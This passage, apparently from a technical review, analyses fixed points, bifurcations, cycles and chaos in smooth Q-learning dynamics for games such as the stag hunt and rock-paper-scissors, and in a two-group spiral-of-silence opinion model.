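The two limits meet at a = 4, b = −2, a point called a cusp. In the coordination game, a = 2β and b = −β, so raising β to 2 reaches the cusp and produces a pitchfork bifurcation. In the stag hunt, a = 3β and b = −2β, so raising β misses the cusp and crosses one of the limits at a ≈ 9.3, b ≈ −6.2, which produces a saddle-node bifurcation. Kianercy and Galstyan likewise found that a saddle-node replaces the pitchfork in most coordination games.

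When there are three fixed points, the outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable. When exploration is too high for three fixed points to exist, the one that remains corresponds to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the option with the higher average payoff against a partner who chooses at random. Against such a partner, hunting stag yields 2.5 and hunting hare yields 3, so agents that explore a lot end up hunting hare, although both would be better off hunting stag together.

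If the agents face different rewards, agent 2 has coefficients c and d in place of a and b. If a and c have opposite signs, as in matching pennies, there is only one fixed point. If they have the same sign, there can be up to three, but only if ac is at least 16. When both agents have the same temperature, extra fixed points occur only in games with several Nash equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, and one fixed point at every β. With Kianercy and Galstyan's rewards (3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector while the other agent gets 0), agents at β = 1 still cooperate 13% of the time.

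When the agents have different temperatures, a game with a single Nash equilibrium can have three fixed points. In one example, agent 1 always does better with A, by 1.1 if agent 2 chooses A and by 0.1 otherwise (in suitable units). Agent 2 does better with A only if agent 1 chooses A more than 80% of the time. Suppose agent 1 has β = 5 and agent 2 nearly always takes its better option. If agent 2 chooses A, agent 1 chooses A 99.6% of the time, so A remains better for agent 2. If agent 2 chooses B, agent 1 chooses A only 62% of the time because its advantage from A is small, so B remains better for agent 2. The second state is not a Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 would earn more by always choosing A. Both states exist only when agent 1's β is between about 1.3 and 13.9. Below that range only the second exists, and above it only the first.

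Kianercy and Galstyan prove that two such agents cannot cycle forever by showing that the equations shrink areas in the (Δ₁, Δ₂) plane. The derivative of each variable's rate of change with respect to that variable is −1, so the area of any patch of starting states falls as e^(−2τ). Paths cannot cross a limit cycle, so the states inside one would have to keep filling the same area, which contradicts the shrinkage. Without cycles, a bounded path in the plane must converge to a fixed point, and if there is only one, every path leads to it.

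The proof concerns the equal-rate equation. Kianercy and Galstyan say in a footnote that agents who update only the option they have just chosen may neglect rarely chosen options, and that dividing each update by the option's frequency would restore their equations. The proof does not cover ordinary Q-learners without this correction, because their four values move at varying speeds. It also does not cover two groups whose members also reward others in their own group, as in the opinion model of Banisch and colleagues, because the Jacobian's diagonal entries are then no longer −1.

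### Cycles with a third agent, chaos with a third option

One more agent is enough to make equal-rate learners cycle. Let agent 1 receive 1 for matching agent 2, agent 2 for matching agent 3, and agent 3 for differing from agent 1. The only fixed point is at zero for all three. The eigenvalues there are −1 − β/2 and the complex pair

λ = −1 + β/4 ± i√3β/4

The real part of the eigenvalue pair turns positive at β = 4. Above that value, the fixed point is unstable and no other exists, so from almost any start the agents keep cycling through their actions. Agent 3 switches away from agent 1's action, agent 2 follows agent 3, agent 1 follows agent 2, and agent 3 has to switch again. Near the threshold, a full cycle takes about 3.6 units of rescaled time, or 36 rounds at α = 0.1. Large-batch learners, who follow the map with steps of α = 0.1, would start to cycle at a slightly lower value, β ≈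 3.5.

Volume also shrinks here, at a rate of −3, but this doesn't rule out a cycle. Shrinkage rules out cycles in a plane because the flow would have to preserve the area inside the closed loop, whereas a closed loop in three dimensions encloses no volume.

The three-agent loop is a version of Jordan's game, one of the two classic examples of learning that fails to converge. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) starts from these examples and says that stable cycles with many players are still poorly understood, even for learners that do not explore. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) shows that learning can also be chaotic with three players who have two options each. Its example uses the replicator equation, which has no exploration term, in a game where every player's choices affect every player's rewards, including their own.

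Two players are enough for chaos if they have three options. Sato and Crutchfield studied rock-paper-scissors with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and tie rewards ε₁ and ε₂ for the two players. At the fixed point where both players choose each option a third of the time, the eigenvalues of the equal-rate equations are, for small tie rewards, approximately

λ = −1 ± β(ε₁ + ε₂)/6 ± iβ/√3

If the tie rewards cancel, the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) and the fixed point is stable at every β. Otherwise, the learners start to oscillate once β|ε₁ + ε₂| exceeds about 6. Sato and Crutchfield found a limit cycle at ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.025, where this threshold is β ≈ 11.5, and a chaotic attractor at ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = −0.365, where it is about 46. Their agents forgot only 1% of their memory per update, which corresponds to β = 100 at a learning sensitivity of 1. A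 significant fraction of the ε₂ values in the range they tried gave chaos, in which two runs with almost identical starting values separate exponentially. The learning equations still shrink any volume of starting values, because they compress it in some directions more than they stretch it in others.

Other learning rules can also begin to oscillate through a Hopf bifurcation. In *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper* (2015), the players use a limited record of past rounds to predict their opponent's next move, and cycles appear once the record is long enough.

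### Random games and the games that always settle

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied two-player games with 50 options per player and rewards drawn at random from a normal distribution. A parameter Γ set the correlation between the two players' rewards, from −1 for zero-sum games to 0 for uncorrelated rewards. The players updated all their values at every step, using expected rewards. In the limit of small steps, these updates give the equal-rate equations, with a temperature equal to memory loss divided by intensity of choice.

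Learning usually settled when Γ was near −1 and the temperature was high, and usually ended in a limit cycle or chaos when Γ was near 0 and the temperature was low. In the most irregular case Galla and Farmer show, an option could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become common. They conjectured that some games are impossible to learn by any method that relies on past data. They also noted that temperatures fitted to laboratory experiments lie in or near the chaotic range, but warned against extrapolating because those experiments used games with few options.

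Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to more players. The range of parameters in which learning converges to a unique fixed point shrank with each added player, and their calculation for games with very many options suggests that it vanishes as the number of players goes to infinity. Outside that range, learning has many stable fixed points if the players' rewards are positively correlated and is chaotic if they are negatively correlated. In zero-sum games, learning with two players is chaotic only in the limit of zero temperature, but with three or more it is chaotic over a range of temperatures. The simulations had to be small, because a game with 10 players and 10 options each requires 100 billion random rewards.

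These results describe typical games only if a typical game has random rewards, and many games of practical interest have more structure. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that smooth Q-learning converges to the set of quantal response equilibria in every weighted potential game, for any number of agents and options, even if the agents' temperatures differ. In a potential game, one function Φ of everyone's choices rises or falls with each agent's gain from switching. For two stag hunters, Garrido-Merchán gives Φ = −1 if both hunt the stag, −2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A hunter who joins a partner at the stag gains 1, and Φ also rises by 1. To account for exploration, Leonardos and Piliouras add each agent's temperature times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. The sum increases along every path until the agents reach a fixed point, which rules out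 cycles and chaos.

### How much exploration a network needs

A high enough temperature makes the fixed point unique and stable in any game, because the agents' choices then hardly respond to the values. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) found that exploration suppresses chaos even in a matching-pennies game that switches between two states. But more exploration also moves the agents further from a Nash equilibrium, so it is useful to know the lowest temperature that keeps the fixed point unique and stable.

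Sanders and colleagues' result suggests that this temperature rises with the number of players, but in their games every player's reward depends on all the others. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) considers agents that each play two-player games with their neighbours on a network and add up the rewards. Averaging over random competitive games with many options, it finds that the stability limit depends on the number of neighbours, not the total number of agents. In a simulation of 50 agents playing a form of rock-paper-scissors, T ≈ 0.3 (β ≈ 3.3) was enough for convergence on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but a much higher temperature was needed when all 50 were connected to one another.

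Leonte and colleagues give a guarantee for networks on which every pair of neighbours plays the same game. The fixed point is unique, and every path leads to it, if each agent's temperature satisfies

T > δρ

The factor δ measures how far the interests of two neighbours coincide. It is the largest factor by which the matrix of their summed rewards, with one entry for each combination of choices, can lengthen a vector. In a zero-sum game δ is zero, so learning converges at any positive temperature. The factor ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each connected pair. If every player has the same number of neighbours, ρ equals that number, so it is 2 on a ring of any size and N − 1 if everyone is connected. For networks with random links, the expected number of neighbours replaces ρ. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*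 (2024) derives related conditions for fixed networks without requiring every pair of neighbours to play the same game.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For two agents in the coordination game, δ = 2 and ρ = 1, so the condition requires T > 2, or β < 0.5, although the fixed point is unique and stable up to β = 2. In Leonte and colleagues' simulations of a rock-paper-scissors game with 150 agents and a 5% chance of a link between any two, their formulas guarantee convergence with 95% probability only above T ≈ 4.9, but the simulated learners converged below T = 2. With a 75% chance of a link, a population of only 25 agents could fail to converge.

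Additional neighbours have an effect partly because they make rewards larger. Both studies add up the rewards from all neighbours, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the fixed points as doubling β. If each agent instead received the average reward, as in the network model of Wang, Hua and Liu, δ would be divided by the number of neighbours. On a network where every agent has the same number of neighbours, Leonte and colleagues' condition would then be T > δ, regardless of that number. Whether these thresholds apply to a model therefore depends on how it combines rewards.

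### Starting points and waiting times

The eigenvalues describe small disturbances of a fixed point but do not show which starting values lead to it. Those starting values form the fixed point's basin of attraction. With a single equation, the basins are easy to find because the unstable fixed point separates them. In the stag hunt at β = 10, it lies at Δ ≈ 0.08, so agents who start above this value end up with the stag and those who start below it end up with the hare. With two or more equations, the boundary is a curve or surface through the unstable fixed point. The eigenvectors give only its direction at that point, and finding the rest usually takes numerical work.

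Basins matter most if β changes over time. Suppose a population hunts stags at β = 10, and β then drops to 3 for a while, so the agents explore more. The stag fixed point no longer exists, and the agents drift towards hunting hares. When β returns to 10, the fixed points and their eigenvalues are the same as before, but the agents are now in the hare basin and stay there, earning 3 instead of 4.

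In *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020), Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues propose using this effect to help a population abandon a wasteful technology that everyone uses only because everyone else does. Reducing all rewards by the same factor, for instance with a temporary tax on both technologies, is equivalent to raising the temperature. In their example, the share of the wasteful technology falls gradually to 69%, drops abruptly to 15% when its fixed point disappears, and keeps falling towards zero after the tax ends. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that such a period of exploration can raise or lower the agents' long-run rewards by any factor, depending on the game and the starting point.

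The length of the period also matters, and estimates of the time needed based on the eigenvalues can be far too short. At β = 3, the only fixed point of the stag hunt has a slope of −0.98, so with α = 0.1 a small disturbance halves in about 7 rounds. But a population that starts at Δ = 1 takes about 155 rounds to fall to Δ = 0. It spends about 100 of those rounds between Δ = 0.8 and Δ = 0.5, close to where the stag fixed point appears at β = 3.11, because the rewards there almost sustain the values and Δ changes very slowly. If β returned to 10 after 100 rounds, the population would still be in the stag fixed point's basin of attraction and would recover.

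Learning is also slow near a bifurcation. In the coordination game at β = 1, Δ takes 4.6 units of rescaled time to shrink from 0.1 to 0.01. At β = 2, the slope at Δ = 0 is zero and Δ shrinks only through the cubic term of tanh, at a rate of about Δ³/3, so the same reduction takes about 15,000 units.

Slow convergence is easily mistaken for a failure to converge. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that an earlier paper reported limit cycles in two-player, two-option games for this reason. Hussain and Belardinelli suspect that some of their own runs, which they stopped after 75,000 steps, were also converging slowly. In Galla and Farmer's random games, some runs followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point. Sanders and colleagues saw this most often at low temperatures when the players' rewards were weakly positively correlated. An unstable eigenvalue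 at one fixed point does not rule out such a collapse, because the path can still lead to another, stable fixed point.

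## A worked case with two groups: speaking out or staying silent

People who think that most others disagree with them tend to keep their opinion to themselves, which makes the opinion look even rarer than it is. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described this process in the 1970s and called it the spiral of silence. In *The dynamics of opinion expression*, Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch (2019) model it with a population of Q-learners, which they reduce to two equations. They work out the fixed points, track how these change with the settings, and compare the results with simulated agents.

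### From N agents to two equations

Each agent holds one of two fixed opinions and learns only whether to voice it. At each step, a randomly chosen agent either stays silent or states its opinion to a random contact. A contact who is also willing to speak then agrees or disagrees. The speaker's reward is 1 − c for agreement, −1 − c for disagreement and −c if the contact stays silent, where c represents the effort of speaking.

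Silence earns zero reward, so the value difference Δ equals Q, the value of speaking. The softmax rule turns Δ into p, here the probability of speaking.

An agent's experience depends on whom it meets. Let h₁ be the share of group 1's contacts that lie inside group 1, and h₂ the same for group 2. If the groups have N₁ and N₂ members, with links of weight q₁₁ inside group 1 and q₁₂ between the groups, then

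h₁ = (N₁ − 1)q₁₁ / [(N₁ − 1)q₁₁ + N₂q₁₂]

A small group can thus have a high h₁ if its members are strongly linked to one another. Gaisbauer and colleagues instead use the ratio of inside to outside contacts. A ratio of 3 corresponds to h₁ = 0.75.

When a member of group 1 speaks, it meets someone from its own group with probability h₁, and that person voices agreement with probability p₁. With probability 1 − h₁ it meets someone from group 2, who objects with probability p₂. The expected reward is h₁p₁ − (1 − h₁)p₂ − c. Putting this into the equal-rate equation, with time in units of 1/α, gives

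dQ₁/dτ = h₁p₁ − (1 − h₁)p₂ − c − Q₁

dQ₂/dτ = h₂p₂ − (1 − h₂)p₁ − c − Q₂

Agents learn about speaking only when they speak, but the derivation leaves out the factors that would account for this, p₁ in the first equation and p₂ in the second. It also assigns every member of a group the same value. Gaisbauer and colleagues justify this by showing that differences within a group are expected to shrink exponentially.

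### Three ways for the population to settle

The Jacobian shows how the groups affect each other near a fixed point. Let s₁ = βp₁(1 − p₁), the change in p₁ per unit of change in Q₁, and define s₂ in the same way. The Jacobian's rows are

(h₁s₁ − 1, −(1 − h₁)s₂)

(−(1 − h₂)s₁, h₂s₂ − 1)

The terms h₁s₁ and h₂s₂ come from approval within each group. When a group's members speak more, speaking becomes more rewarding for all of them. The off-diagonal entries are negative because each group discourages the other from speaking.

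Take β = 10, c = 0.1 and h₁ = h₂ = 0.75. If both groups have the same value Q, each equation gives Q = 0.5p − 0.1. Together with the softmax rule, this has one solution, Q ≈ 0.39 and p ≈ 0.98, so both groups nearly always speak. Here s₁ and s₂ are both about 0.194, and for equal groups the eigenvalues are

λ = (2h − 1)s − 1 and λ = s − 1

or about −0.90 and −0.81. The first eigenvalue governs disturbances that move both groups in the same direction, and the second governs those that move them in opposite directions. Both are negative, so the state is stable.

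The system has two other stable states. If group 1 is already speaking and group 2 is not, the values settle at Q₁ ≈ 0.64 and Q₂ ≈ −0.32. Members of group 1 then speak 99.8% of the time and members of group 2 only 4%. This state is stable because both eigenvalues are negative, at about −0.99 and −0.72. The other stable state is its mirror image, with group 2 speaking. Two unstable fixed points separate the three stable ones.

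At β = 10 there is no stable state in which everyone is silent, although universal silence is a Nash equilibrium whenever speaking has a cost, because a lone speaker incurs the cost c and gets no response. Silence doesn't last because the agents explore too much. Even with Q = −0.1, the value of speaking to a silent audience, they would speak 27% of the time. Most of their listeners share their opinion, so the expected reward for speaking rises to 0.5 × 0.27 − 0.1 ≈ 0.03 and speaking spreads. Universal silence becomes stable only when β exceeds about 42.

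The equations also cannot produce cycles. Unlike in matching pennies, the off-diagonal entries never have opposite signs, so paths cannot spiral around a fixed point. Replacing Q₂ with −Q₂, which counts silence instead of speech for group 2, makes these entries positive and the system cooperative in Benaïm and Hirsch's sense. By a standard result, every bounded path of a cooperative system in the plane converges to a fixed point, which rules out large cycles as well.

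### Changing the cost, the exploration and the cohesion

For equal groups, the second eigenvalue reaches zero at s = 1, before the first one does. A state in which the groups behave alike therefore loses stability through a pitchfork bifurcation, where a small lead for one group starts to grow at the expense of the other. The states in which only one group speaks appear or vanish in saddle-node bifurcations. At β = 10 and h₁ = h₂ = 0.75, these conditions divide the possible costs into five ranges.

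| Cost c | Stable states |
|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | both groups speak |
| 0.04 to 0.24 | both speak, or either one speaks alone |
| 0.24 to 0.26 | either one speaks alone |
| 0.26 to 0.46 | neither speaks, or either one speaks alone |
| Above 0.46 | neither speaks |

Gaisbauer and colleagues report the same sequence of bifurcations. They interpret a negative cost as an urge to speak, such as a felt duty to voice an unpopular view. They also vary group 1's cost while holding group 2's at 0.1, with h₁ = h₂ ≈ 0.70. Group 1 always speaks if its cost is strongly negative. As its cost rises, a state in which it is silent appears at about 0, the state in which both groups speak vanishes at about 0.15, and above about 0.4 group 1 never speaks. A platform or a government can thus silence one side by making it somewhat harder for that side to speak, without changing anyone's opinion.

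The effect of β is less regular. At h₁ = h₂ ≈ 0.70 and c = 0.1, Gaisbauer and colleagues find a single stable state at low β. At β ≈ 5, a pitchfork bifurcation makes this state unstable, and one group comes to speak more than the other. Just above β = 6, another pitchfork makes joint speech stable again, alongside the two one-sided states. The condition s = 1 gives the same thresholds, at β ≈ 5.03 and β ≈ 6.03. Joint speech is unstable between them because s = βp(1 − p) is largest at intermediate β. At low β, choices barely respond to the values, while at high β both groups speak almost all the time, and a small change in value barely changes how often they speak.

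Slightly more cohesive groups avoid this problem. At h₁ = h₂ = 0.75, s never exceeds about 0.75 in the state where both groups speak, so that state is stable at every β.

Cohesion can also differ between the groups. With β = 10, c = 0.1 and h₂ ≈ 0.70, group 1 is always silent if less than about a third of its contacts are its own members. Above that level, it can also speak alone if it has a head start. Both groups can speak together once h₁ reaches about 0.67, and the state in which group 1 is silent disappears at h₁ ≈ 0.81. If h₂ is instead about 0.62, the two groups never speak together, and group 1 always ends up speaking alone if it is cohesive enough.

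None of these thresholds refers directly to the size of a group, which is why a minority can dominate. Banisch, Gaisbauer and Olbrich (2022), in *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers*, work through a case with 100 agents in the minority and 200 in the majority, at β = 8 and c = 0. If any two agents have the same 5% chance of a link, a third of a minority member's contacts share its opinion, compared with two thirds for the majority. The only stable state has Q₁ ≈ −0.66 and Q₂ ≈ 0.66, so majority members speak 99.5% of the time and minority members about 0.5%. (The paper prints 6.7% for the minority, which does not fit the value of Q₁.)

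Raising the chance of a link within the minority to 20% makes h₁ nearly equal to h₂, and either group can then silence the other. When the minority speaks and the majority is silent, a majority member who speaks up gets almost no approval from its allies. About a third of its contacts belong to the minority, and nearly all of those object. At 35%, the minority always speaks, and the majority may or may not.

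Cohesion cannot always make up for a group's small size, because a group cannot have more links than pairs of members. Gaisbauer and colleagues calculate that in a population of 100 with a cross-group link weight of 0.2, a minority of less than 22% cannot sustain joint speech even if all its members have links of full weight. They derive this limit from the Nash equilibria, so it applies to agents who do not explore. Exploration raises the cohesion that joint speech requires. For equal groups with c = 0.1, the Nash condition is h > 0.55, but at β = 10 joint speech is stable only above h ≈ 0.67.

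### Finding the saddle-nodes

One eigenvalue is zero at a saddle-node, so the determinant of the Jacobian, which is the product of the eigenvalues, is zero too:

(1 − h₁s₁)(1 − h₂s₂) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)s₁s₂

This condition and the two fixed-point equations determine Q₁, Q₂ and the critical value of the parameter being varied. For h₁ = h₂ = 0.75 and c = 0.1, they give β ≈ 6.95, where the one-sided states first appear. At that point the quieter group still speaks about 25% of the time. The determinant is also zero at a pitchfork, so a solution with Q₁ = Q₂ needs a separate check.

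Castillo and Cozzo (2025), in *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics*, derive the condition geometrically. They draw the curve on which Q₁ stops changing and the curve on which Q₂ stops changing, and look for the point where the two touch. Since p(1 − p) = 1/(4cosh²(βQ/2)), the determinant condition in their notation should read

(4cosh²(βQ₁/2) − βh₁)(4cosh²(βQ₂/2) − βh₂) = β²(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)

The paper's printed formula appears to misplace factors of β. It amounts to the same equation with h₁ and h₂ in place of βh₁ and βh₂ on the left, and β in place of β² on the right. The two versions agree only at β = 1. For h₁ = h₂ = 0.75, the printed version has no solution below β = 169, although the equations have a saddle-node at β = 6.95. The paper's bifurcation diagrams agree fairly well with its simulations, so the error probably affects only the printed formula.

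### A test near the boundary

To compare the equations with the agents they replace, Gaisbauer and colleagues simulated 200 agents, 100 in each group, and averaged 50 runs for each learning rate. The cost was 0.1, and the link weights of 0.04 within group 1, 0.15 within group 2 and 0.05 between the groups give h₁ ≈ 0.44 and h₂ ≈ 0.75. Joint speech is impossible at such a low h₁, so the equations have two stable fixed points, with one group speaking at each. All runs started at Q₁ = 0 and Q₂ = −0.25, close to the boundary between the two basins of attraction. The equations predict that group 1 will end up speaking alone from this start, although it is less cohesive.

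At α = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the average path went to the predicted fixed point. At α = 0.1, it crossed into the other basin and ended some distance from the fixed point there.

The start was a demanding choice if β was 10, as in the paper's other examples. The boundary at Q₁ = 0 then lies between Q₂ = −0.22 and −0.21, so the start is only 0.03 to 0.04 inside the predicted basin. At α = 0.1, a single approving reply raises the value of a speaker in group 2 from −0.25 to −0.135, well past the boundary. At α = 0.01, the same reply raises it by about 0.01. One agent's value does not decide the outcome for a group of 100, but a single step at α = 0.1 can be much larger than the distance from the start to the boundary.

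Averaging the runs also makes the failure harder to interpret. Even if every run ended exactly at one of the two fixed points, most with group 2 speaking and a few with group 1 speaking, their average would lie between the two points. The distance that remained at α = 0.1 could therefore come from a shift in the resting point, a mixture of outcomes, or both.

Gaisbauer and colleagues state that the basins of the equations and of the agents coincide exactly as α goes to zero. The two successful learning rates support this for one starting point but do not establish it for all others, especially since the factors p₁ and p₂ are missing however small α is.

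### Networks with friends of friends

In this test, all members of a group had the same mixture of contacts. Gaisbauer and colleagues acknowledge that real social networks are less uniform, with some very active and well-connected people and others on the margins. Castillo and Cozzo therefore put the same learners on networks that grow by a more realistic process, taken from *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018).

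In that process, a randomly chosen agent considers a new contact. The candidate is a friend of a friend with a probability called the triadic closure probability, and otherwise anyone in the population. The agent accepts candidates from its own group more readily than others, and drops a random old contact for each new one it accepts. Triadic closure strengthens the effect of this preference. If two equal groups each have 70% of their contacts inside the group, a friend of a friend belongs to one's own group with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 0.5 for a random stranger. Asikainen and colleagues show that triadic closure can turn even a mild preference into strong separation. Sometimes one group instead becomes a core that links almost only to itself, while the other group forms a periphery whose members also link mostly to the core.

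Castillo and Cozzo let the network settle and then hold it fixed while the agents learn. They put the resulting h₁ and h₂ into the two equations and find that a moderate amount of triadic closure helps a minority speak, because it surrounds the minority's members with allies. A large amount can entrench the majority by turning it into the core. The model also assumes that agents choose contacts by group, which is awkward because they must then recognise the group of someone who never speaks. Castillo and Cozzo suppose that a visible trait closely related to the opinion makes this possible.

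Simulations on these networks agree with the equations in several respects. Castillo and Cozzo grew a separate network of 1,000 agents for each triadic closure probability, with β = 10 and c = 0.2. They found the predicted jumps between states, and ranges in which several states were possible. The jumps were slightly shifted from their predicted positions, which they attribute to slow learning near the bifurcations. They also ran 100 simulations for each of three network sizes, up to 100,000 agents, and the final values clustered more closely around the predicted ones in larger networks.

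The equations fail most clearly on joint speech. They predict it for a network with two equal groups, a triadic closure probability of 0.785, β = 20 and c = 0.2, but it did not appear in the simulations. Further simulations on networks of this type, with 10,000 agents and varying β, also produced no joint speech, although the other states agreed well with the prediction.

Castillo and Cozzo attribute this to variation among agents. In the averaged network equations, h₁ and h₂ are roughly 0.7, only slightly above the value of about 0.68 that joint speech requires at these settings. Many agents have a smaller share of allies than the average. When everyone speaks, an agent whose own share is h expects a reward of 2h − 1 − 0.2, which is negative if h is below 0.6. Such agents learn to stay silent, so their allies receive less approval. Speech is less fragile when only one group speaks, because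 its speakers face hardly any objections and need fewer allies.

When the two groups differ in how strongly they prefer their own members, the averaged equations can also give wrong values for h₁ and h₂. The learning equations use these values as inputs, so their predictions can be wrong even if they describe the learning perfectly.

The closer agreement in larger networks could reflect less learning noise as well as more regular networks, because learning noise also averages out across a larger group. The paper does not state the learning rate α for these runs, which makes the two effects harder to separate. Repeating the runs on the same networks with a smaller α would separate them.

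### Silence that outlasts its cause

The outcome can depend on the past, which physicists call hysteresis, as in the stag hunt, where a temporary drop in β had lasting effects. In the example with β = 10, c = 0.1 and h₂ ≈ 0.70, a silent group 1 stays silent as its cohesion h₁ rises, until its silent state disappears at h₁ ≈ 0.81 and both groups speak. If h₁ then falls, both keep speaking down to h₁ ≈ 0.67.

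Asikainen and colleagues found that the same settings can lead to different lasting network structures, depending on the starting network and on chance. A temporary change in how a platform suggests contacts could therefore have lasting effects on both the network and people's habits of speaking out.

Castillo and Cozzo tested for hysteresis with 10,000 agents, 20% of them in the minority, at β = 10 and c = 0.2. They raised and then lowered the triadic closure probability in small steps, letting the network and then the agents settle after each one. The agents showed hysteresis, but over a narrower range than the equations predict. According to Castillo and Cozzo, agents with unusual contacts change their behaviour early and lead others to change too, so the population leaves a state before the point where the equations predict that the state disappears.

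## Ignoring how often each option is chosen

A hunter who goes after the stag learns nothing about hares in that round, so the hunter's estimate of the hare's value doesn't change. If the hunter rarely chooses hares, that estimate can stay wrong for a very long time. The equal-rate equation leaves out this delay. Sometimes the omission changes only the predicted speed of learning, but it can also cause the equation to miss an oscillation or a phase that lasts millions of rounds.

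### An equation with two speeds

The frequency-aware equation keeps the factors p and 1 − p that the equal-rate equation drops. With the discount term included, and M standing for the larger of the two values, it is

dQ_A/dt = αp(r_A + γM − Q_A)

dQ_B/dt = α(1 − p)(r_B + γM − Q_B)

An agent with α = 0.1 that chooses A 99% of the time learns about A at a rate of 0.099 and about B at a rate of 0.001. Goll and colleagues use the same expected changes in a map that takes one step per round, which makes little difference at the small learning rates they study.

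Subtracting the second line from the first no longer gives an equation for Δ alone. Let L be the average of the two values, (Q_A + Q_B)/2. Then

dΔ/dt = α[p·r_A − (1 − p)r_B − Δ/2 + (2p − 1)(γM − L)]

The last term depends on the level of the values as well as their difference, and it vanishes in general only at p = 1/2. Two agents with the same Δ can therefore behave identically but learn different things from the same experience. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, give this dependence on level as one of two reasons why the replicator form of the equation misdescribes Q-learners. The other is the assumption of equal speeds. In one of their tests, all agents started identical, with a value of 4 for both options, at β = 3 and α = 0.1. The replicator form still did not match the average of 100 simulation runs.

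The table shows how much the level matters in the stag hunt by comparing three populations at β = 3 and α = 0.1. All start with Δ = 0.5, so all initially hunt the stag 82% of the time.

| Starting values (stag, hare) | Change in Δ per round, equal-rate | Change in Δ per round, frequency-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | −0.005 | +0.187 |
| 3.5 and 3 | −0.005 | −0.004 |
| 10.5 and 10 | −0.005 | −0.448 |

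In the first population both values are far too low, and the stag's value rises faster because the agents hunt stags more often, which makes them hunt hares even less. Under the equal-rate equation, Δ falls to zero in about 33 rounds and the agents end up hunting hares. Under the frequency-aware equation, the stag's value climbs to almost 4 while the hare's value stays near 0.09, and an agent then tries a hare only about once in 120,000 rounds. The population switches to hares only after the hare's value catches up, which takes roughly 160,000 rounds. It must switch eventually because hunting hares is the only fixed point at β = 3. The long stag-hunting phase before the switch is called metastable because it lasts very long but is not a fixed point.

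If the starting values are too high, by contrast, whichever option the agent tries loses value, so the agent moves on to the other and neglects neither.

### What happens to the fixed points

For either option a, let p_a be the probability of choosing it and G_a the gap r_a + γM − Q_a. In rescaled time, Q_a changes at rate G_a in the equal-rate equation and at rate p_a·G_a in the frequency-aware equation. Since p_a is never zero, both equations have the same fixed points, with or without discounting.

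For the stability of a fixed point, the product rule gives

∂(p_a·G_a)/∂Q_b = p_a·∂G_a/∂Q_b + G_a·∂p_a/∂Q_b

At a fixed point, G_a is zero, so the last term disappears. The frequency-aware Jacobian is therefore the equal-rate Jacobian with each row multiplied by the probability of choosing that row's option. With several agents, the Jacobian has one row for each value of each agent.

Multiplying the rows by positive numbers multiplies the determinant by their product, so the two determinants have the same sign and are zero at the same points. Saddle-node and pitchfork bifurcations need a zero determinant, so the frequency factors cannot change the β at which they occur. The coordination game still bifurcates at β = 2, and the stag hunt still gains its second stable state at β ≈ 3.11. Because the sign is unchanged, a fixed point with an odd number of positive eigenvalues, such as the middle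 one of three in those games, cannot become stable.

The frequency factors can, however, change when an oscillation starts. For a two-by-two matrix, the start depends on the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and the factors weight these entries differently. If one entry is positive and belongs to an often chosen option, while the other is negative and belongs to a rarely chosen one, the weighting can turn a negative trace positive.

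At p = 1/2 the weights are equal, and they halve every eigenvalue without changing its sign. Learners in matching pennies therefore still spiral inwards when α is small, but at half the speed.

### Back to speaking out and staying silent

In the opinion model of Gaisbauer and colleagues, each group learns only the value of speaking. Restoring the missing factors gives

dQ₁/dτ = p₁[h₁p₁ − (1 − h₁)p₂ − c − Q₁]

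dQ₂/dτ = p₂[h₂p₂ − (1 − h₂)p₁ − c − Q₂]

Here the factors cannot change the stability of any fixed point. Let J be the equal-rate Jacobian. Its off-diagonal entries are both negative, because each group discourages the other, so their product is positive. If a fixed point is stable under the equal-rate equations, the determinant of J is positive, so the product of the diagonal entries exceeds that of the off-diagonal entries and is also positive. The diagonal entries therefore have the same sign, and since their sum is negative, both are negative. Multiplying one by p₁ and the other by p₂ leaves both negative and the determinant positive, so the fixed point is also stable under the frequency-aware equations.

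An unstable fixed point stays unstable for a similar reason. If the determinant is negative, it remains negative. If the determinant and trace are both positive, both diagonal entries are positive and remain positive. Cycles are still impossible because each group's influence on the other remains negative everywhere. None of the thresholds for cost, cohesion and β in the two-group model change.

Ignoring how often each option is chosen changes how fast disturbances die out, sometimes by a lot. In the state at β = 10, c = 0.1 and h₁ = h₂ = 0.75 where group 1 speaks and group 2 speaks only 4% of the time, the slower eigenvalue is −0.72 in the equal-rate equations and −0.028 in the frequency-aware ones. A disturbance of group 2's value takes about 25 times longer to die out in the frequency-aware equations, because its members so rarely try speaking.

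Basins of attraction can also change, because they depend on the whole path and on the relative speeds along it. In the setting that Gaisbauer and colleagues simulated, again assuming β = 10, the boundary between the two basins at Q₁ = 0 lies near Q₂ = −0.215 in the equal-rate equations and about −0.17 with the factors restored. For a population that starts between the two boundaries, at Q₂ = −0.19, the equal-rate equations predict that only group 2 will end up speaking, while the frequency-aware equations predict that only group 1 will. At this starting point, group 1 speaks half the time and group 2 about 13% of the time, so group 1 learns almost four times as fast.

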